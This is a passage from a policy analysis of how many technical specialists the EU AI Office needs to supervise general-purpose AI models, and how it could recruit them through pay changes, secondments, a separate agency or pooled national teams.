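*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) gives a third figure of up to 140 people. It is based on the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new EU agency that will have about ten employees for each financial group it supervises directly. Zenner and Koomen apply that ratio to the 10 to 14 companies they expect a regulator to supervise for GPAI models and data processing. Some of the staff would therefore enforce data law rather than the AI Act. The ratio may also suit banks better than AI developers, because a new model can require tests that did not exist a year earlier. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Euronews,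 2026) reports that Zenner runs Voss's parliamentary office, so this figure is not fully independent of Voss's target.

The Commission has published an estimate for only part of the work. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), slides the Commission presented to Member States, puts the need at 53 full-time staff for the AI systems that the Omnibus would move to the AI Office. The Commission planned to find 15 of them internally, leaving 38, which is also the number of new posts it later proposed for 2027. The Commission therefore seems to have calculated the 38 posts for AI systems such as chatbots, with no allowance for frontier models. But the recruitment call for 2027 also includes jobs testing GPAI models. If the new staff do both, one of the two tasks will get fewer people than the Commission thought it needed.

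The open letter of July 2026 was about how to use the staff the office already had. Researchers and civil-society organisations asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Soares mentions no staffing target in her report on the letter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told her that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. This makes sense for a small team, although other providers would then get little attention.

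### What the Digital Services Act team shows

The DSA team, with its promised 200 staff, would have 11 or 12 people for each of the 17 or 18 companies that Zenner and Koomen count under that law. At the same ratio, supervising 10 to 14 AI developers would take about 110 to 165 people. The AI Office's two enforcement units have five to seven people per developer, and the regulation and compliance unit also works on other parts of the AI Act.

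A larger team did not bring quick decisions. The DSA's obligations for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. It took its first infringement decision, also against X, in December 2025, as Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) notes. That was 28 months after the obligations began. Christoph adds that the DSA team could draw on years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office can learn procedure from those colleagues, but not how to evaluate a frontier model.

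There is some evidence that a regulator's size matters. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty, who compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that larger ones tended to have a better reputation for the quality of their work. That may be partly because successful authorities find it easier to get money for staff. Competition authorities can also choose from many qualified lawyers and economists, whereas few people have frontier AI experience. The AI Office could reach Voss's target by hiring about 130 policy graduates without gaining anyone who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

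The Centre for Future Generations calls talent the "number one bottleneck" and judges the British and American institutes by the experience of the people they hired. It would be more useful for the AI Office to set a target for the number of employees who have trained, attacked or evaluated a large model. The office could also require at least two specialists for each kind of systemic risk, so that one resignation would not leave any of those risks without a specialist.

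### A workload estimate

Suppose that ten companies develop models with systemic risk, roughly the number that Virkkunen said had received the safety questions. Each company releases three models a year that differ enough from earlier ones to need a new assessment. Each specialist at the AI Office has 30 weeks a year for assessments, after holidays, training, meetings and the supervision of contractors. The calculation is then:

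specialists needed = companies × releases per year × staff-weeks per assessment ÷ weeks available per specialist

With 30 assessments a year and 30 weeks per specialist, the office needs one specialist for every staff-week that an assessment takes.

Reading a developer's documentation on all five kinds of systemic risk and asking about the gaps might take eight staff-weeks. Testing the model thoroughly for one kind of risk might take four people six weeks, or 24 staff-weeks. Writing up the results and discussing them with the developer might take another eight. An assessment that tests for one kind of risk would then take 40 staff-weeks, so the office would need 40 specialists. Testing for all five would take 136 staff-weeks and require 136 specialists.

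| Assumption | Base value | Range | Specialists needed across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 5–14 | 20–56 |
| Releases that need an assessment, per company and year | 3 | 1–8 | 13–107 |
| Staff-weeks per assessment | 40 | 8–136 | 8–136 |
| Weeks available per specialist and year | 30 | 25–35 | 34–48 |

The time spent on each assessment changes the result most, and it is also the assumption the Commission controls most directly, because it can decide how much testing to do itself. The number of releases has the second-largest effect, so the AI Office could save a lot of work by deciding which updates are too small to need an assessment. All these values are guesses, and the staff-week figures are the least certain because the AI Office has not published an evaluation that would show how long one takes.

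These results count only technical specialists. If the office also needs one lawyer, policy officer or manager for every two specialists, the base case requires 60 people and the most thorough case requires 204. At that ratio, Pour Demain's figure of 160 people would include about 107 specialists, enough to test every release for nearly four of the five kinds of risk. That is perhaps more thorough supervision than lawmakers intended, since Article 92 of the AI Act limits when the Commission can compel an evaluation.

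Investigations would increase the number of experts needed. If the expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic each kept ten people busy for a year, half the specialists in the base case would have no time for new models. The AI Safety unit has about 40 people including managers and assistants, so it probably cannot manage even the base case without contractors.

### Which remedy relieves which constraint?

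| Remedy | Constraint it would relieve | Main obstacle | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher grades or a pay allowance | low pay | limited posts, and staff rules shared by all EU institutions | UK AISI's allowance |
| Exceptions to the citizenship rule | small pool of candidates | objections from national governments | Fiona Scott Morton's appointment in 2023 |
| Faster selection | loss of candidates who are waiting | duty to treat applicants equally | UK AISI's freedom from usual procedures |
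| Paid secondments | lack of recent experience | conflicts of interest | seconded national experts |
| Training | shortage of experienced candidates | time, and the six-year limit on contracts | AI policy fellowships |
| Separate agency | dependence on the Commission's budget and politics | legal limits on agencies' powers | AMLA |
| Pooled national teams | the same skills needed in 27 countries | national control of investigations | France's planned pool of experts |
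| Further centralisation | duplicated work | loss of national powers | the AI Omnibus |

#### Pay, citizenship and speed

Hiring 40 specialists as officials at grade AD 8, rather than on the contract in the earlier example, would add about €1.9 million a year in basic salary. This would not require new legislation, but it would require official or temporary posts, which the EU budget limits. The Commission wanted to pay for the Omnibus staff from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital projects. Programme money of this kind usually pays for contract staff, which may explain why the office offers such weak contracts.

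An allowance like UK AISI's would go further. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the staff rules, and other departments with scarce specialists could then ask for the same allowance. Such a change would respond to András Baneth's criticism of the rigid pay scales, reported by Transformer. The most likely objection is that this would be unfair, since a lawyer might earn much less than an engineer working on the same case.

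Using the existing exceptions to the citizenship rule more often would cost almost nothing. None of the people Transformer quotes proposes abolishing the rule. Given the objections to Scott Morton, a narrow exception might be easiest to defend. Foreign specialists could design and run tests, while EU citizens decide what to do about the results. The Commission already divides the work this way in its contracts with American evaluators.

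Faster hiring would help noticeably even without extra posts. If the office filled 40 funded jobs six months earlier, it would gain 20 person-years of work, about half of what the AI Safety unit does in a year. The office could replace the multiple-choice test with a practical exercise, such as finding the mistake in an evaluation, and make offers within weeks. Officials would still need clear criteria, because rejected applicants can challenge an unfair selection. Risto Uuk told Transformer that the slow pace was "concerning", but faster selection cannot help while the office waits for a budget.

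The Centre for Future Generations wanted the Commission to open its senior scientific jobs to outsiders, because a well-qualified leader attracts other scientists. The Commission has done this for the most important post by appointing Alessandro Abate from Oxford. It is too early to tell whether he will attract others.

#### Secondments and training

Under a paid secondment, a researcher would work for the AI Office for a year or two without giving up her permanent job at a university. The office would get someone with recent experience, and the Commission would reimburse the university for her salary or for a replacement. The existing scheme for seconded national experts could serve as a model.

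Secondments from AI developers would bring the most useful knowledge but also the most serious risk of industry capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it supervises. An engineer on loan from one developer could see a competitor's confidential documents and then return to her employer. She might also hesitate to criticise a practice her own company follows.

Zenner and Koomen warn that relying on experts with undisclosed ties lets companies influence the rules meant to bind them. They propose a new agency whose advisers would have to declare past and present business relationships with supervised companies in a permanent register, and wait before working on a case about a former client. The waiting period would reduce the risk of capture, but a long one would make some of an adviser's knowledge out of date. Universities and independent evaluators are therefore better sources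 of seconded experts than AI developers.

Training would help the office recruit from the much larger group of AI engineers without frontier experience. For example, it could hire an engineer from Munich who has trained image-recognition models and place her with one of its contractors for six months. At the pay in the earlier example, training 20 people this way would cost about €740,000 in salaries. Afterwards they would have at most five and a half years left on their contracts, and some would leave sooner because the training made them attractive to developers. Training also takes experienced people's time, which is what the AI Safety unit lacks most.

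#### A separate agency

Zenner and Koomen want to turn HaDEA, an EU agency in Brussels that manages health and digital funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would investigate and fine online platforms and GPAI providers under several laws, and have a staff of 450 to 500. About 350 would come from the Commission's existing enforcement teams and 100 to 150 from Member States, civil society and industry. The figure of 350 is based on planned staffing, and many of those posts do not exist yet. The agency would start with mostly the same frontier AI specialists the Commission has now.

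The legal obstacle is the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* judgment, which limits EU agencies to clearly defined executive powers. A 2014 judgment allowed them more discretion, provided it has precise limits. Zenner and Koomen think a law could meet these conditions, and AMLA is a recent example of an agency that can impose heavy fines. Bruegel recommends such an agency for the DSA but considers it unsuitable for the AI Act for now. It also notes that systemic risks under both laws are not yet well defined in practice, which makes an agency's discretion harder to limit precisely. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant AI Act rules will have been in force for two years by 2028. But if the Commission decides few cases before then, the meaning of systemic risk may still be unclear.

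The strongest reason for an agency is political independence. The Commission enforces digital law against American companies while negotiating with their government over trade and security, and an agency with no role in those talks could not trade away enforcement in them. But independence would not by itself bring in more experts. The agency would probably follow the same staff rules as other EU agencies, so candidates would face similar pay scales and citizenship requirements. Zenner and Koomen would also leave the Commission to decide which models pose systemic risk, so some experts would have to stay there, dividing an already small team.

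Zenner and Koomen's funding proposal could make more difference to hiring. Large platforms already pay the Commission a fee under the DSA, currently 0.05% of worldwide net income, and the proposal would extend such fees to other laws. Legislators could add a fee to the AI Act without creating an agency, but they would need a different formula, because a developer that makes no profit would pay nothing under the DSA's.

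The Commission told Member States in December 2025 that its new powers did not require an agency. Zenner and Koomen also expect opposition from well-resourced national authorities, governments that want to limit spending, and some technology companies.

Companies can also influence the debate about reform. According to Zenner and Koomen, the think tank CERRE has proposed an even more powerful European Digital Agency, and its members include companies that such an agency would supervise. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) acknowledges support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but states that the views are the authors' own. The companies' involvement is no reason to reject the proposal, but readers should know about it.

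The Centre for Future Generations has suggested another kind of institution, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. If the Commission's rules prevented it from hiring outside scientists, this laboratory could develop trustworthy AI while the AI Office concentrated on regulation. The laboratory could also give researchers in the EU a place to gain frontier experience, but it would be of little use to the AI Office for several years and might at first compete with it for recruits.

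#### Pooled teams and further centralisation

The Commission's main argument for moving work on AI systems to the AI Office was that it would need fewer people. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission estimated that 53 full-time staff in Brussels could do work that would require 117 across the Member States. The Commission had an interest in this result because it was defending its own proposal. But centralising the work would probably still reduce the staff needed, since one specialist in Brussels can examine a chatbot that people use in all 27 countries.

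Zenner and Koomen object that centralisation has not made enforcement consistent or protected it from politics. They report that Ireland and Germany have resisted proposals for standalone EU regulators. Ireland hosts most of the large American platforms, and Germany defends the powers of its federal and state authorities. Further centralisation would also give national authorities even less reason to hire engineers. The Commission told governments that their existing staff would still be needed, because national authorities would continue to supervise most AI systems.

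Countries could pool specialists while each national authority still made its own decisions. If five small Member States each paid for two specialists, they would have a team of ten, large enough for one person to concentrate on cybersecurity and another on bias. Their laws would have to let the team see confidential files, and they would have to agree whose case comes first when several need help at once.

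For the proposed agency, Zenner and Koomen favour joint teams of EU staff and officials on loan from national authorities, as at AMLA. They want to start with a forum in 2027 where the EU's digital regulators would share information and methods, an idea they take from a forum of four British regulators. The EU forum could save experts from repeating one another's work, but it would have no binding powers and few staff of its own.

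### Would lighter rules need fewer experts?

Alternatively, the EU could give officials less to check by exempting more companies or requiring fewer documents. In the workload estimate, supervising five developers instead of ten would halve the number of specialists needed. In 2024 reports, former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta criticised the EU's fragmented rules. Zenner and Koomen think Brussels read the reports too selectively, as evidence of overregulation. The Digital Omnibus followed in November 2025.

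This argument is stronger for AI systems than for frontier models. The delay to the high-risk rules gives national authorities more time to hire, but the same reform gave the AI Office more work. Voss's comparison with UK AISI suggests that a government needs experts to understand frontier models even when it has no rules to enforce. If developers had fewer reporting duties, officials might even need more technical skill, because they would have to find the missing information themselves.

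### What the budget negotiators have decided

The Omnibus sets no budget for the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to move €12 million from the Digital Europe Programme to pay for the additional staff and the EU's regulatory sandbox. At €74,000 each, 38 new contract agents would cost about €2.8 million a year, so the money would last a little over four years if the AI Office spent none of it on the sandbox, office space or pensions.

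No decision on the AI Office's long-term funding has become public. In July 2025, the Commission proposed an EU budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, as WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* reports, and negotiations were still under way in September 2026. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. Both deadlines fall after the new budget period begins, so the negotiators will probably set the office's funding before they see either evaluation.
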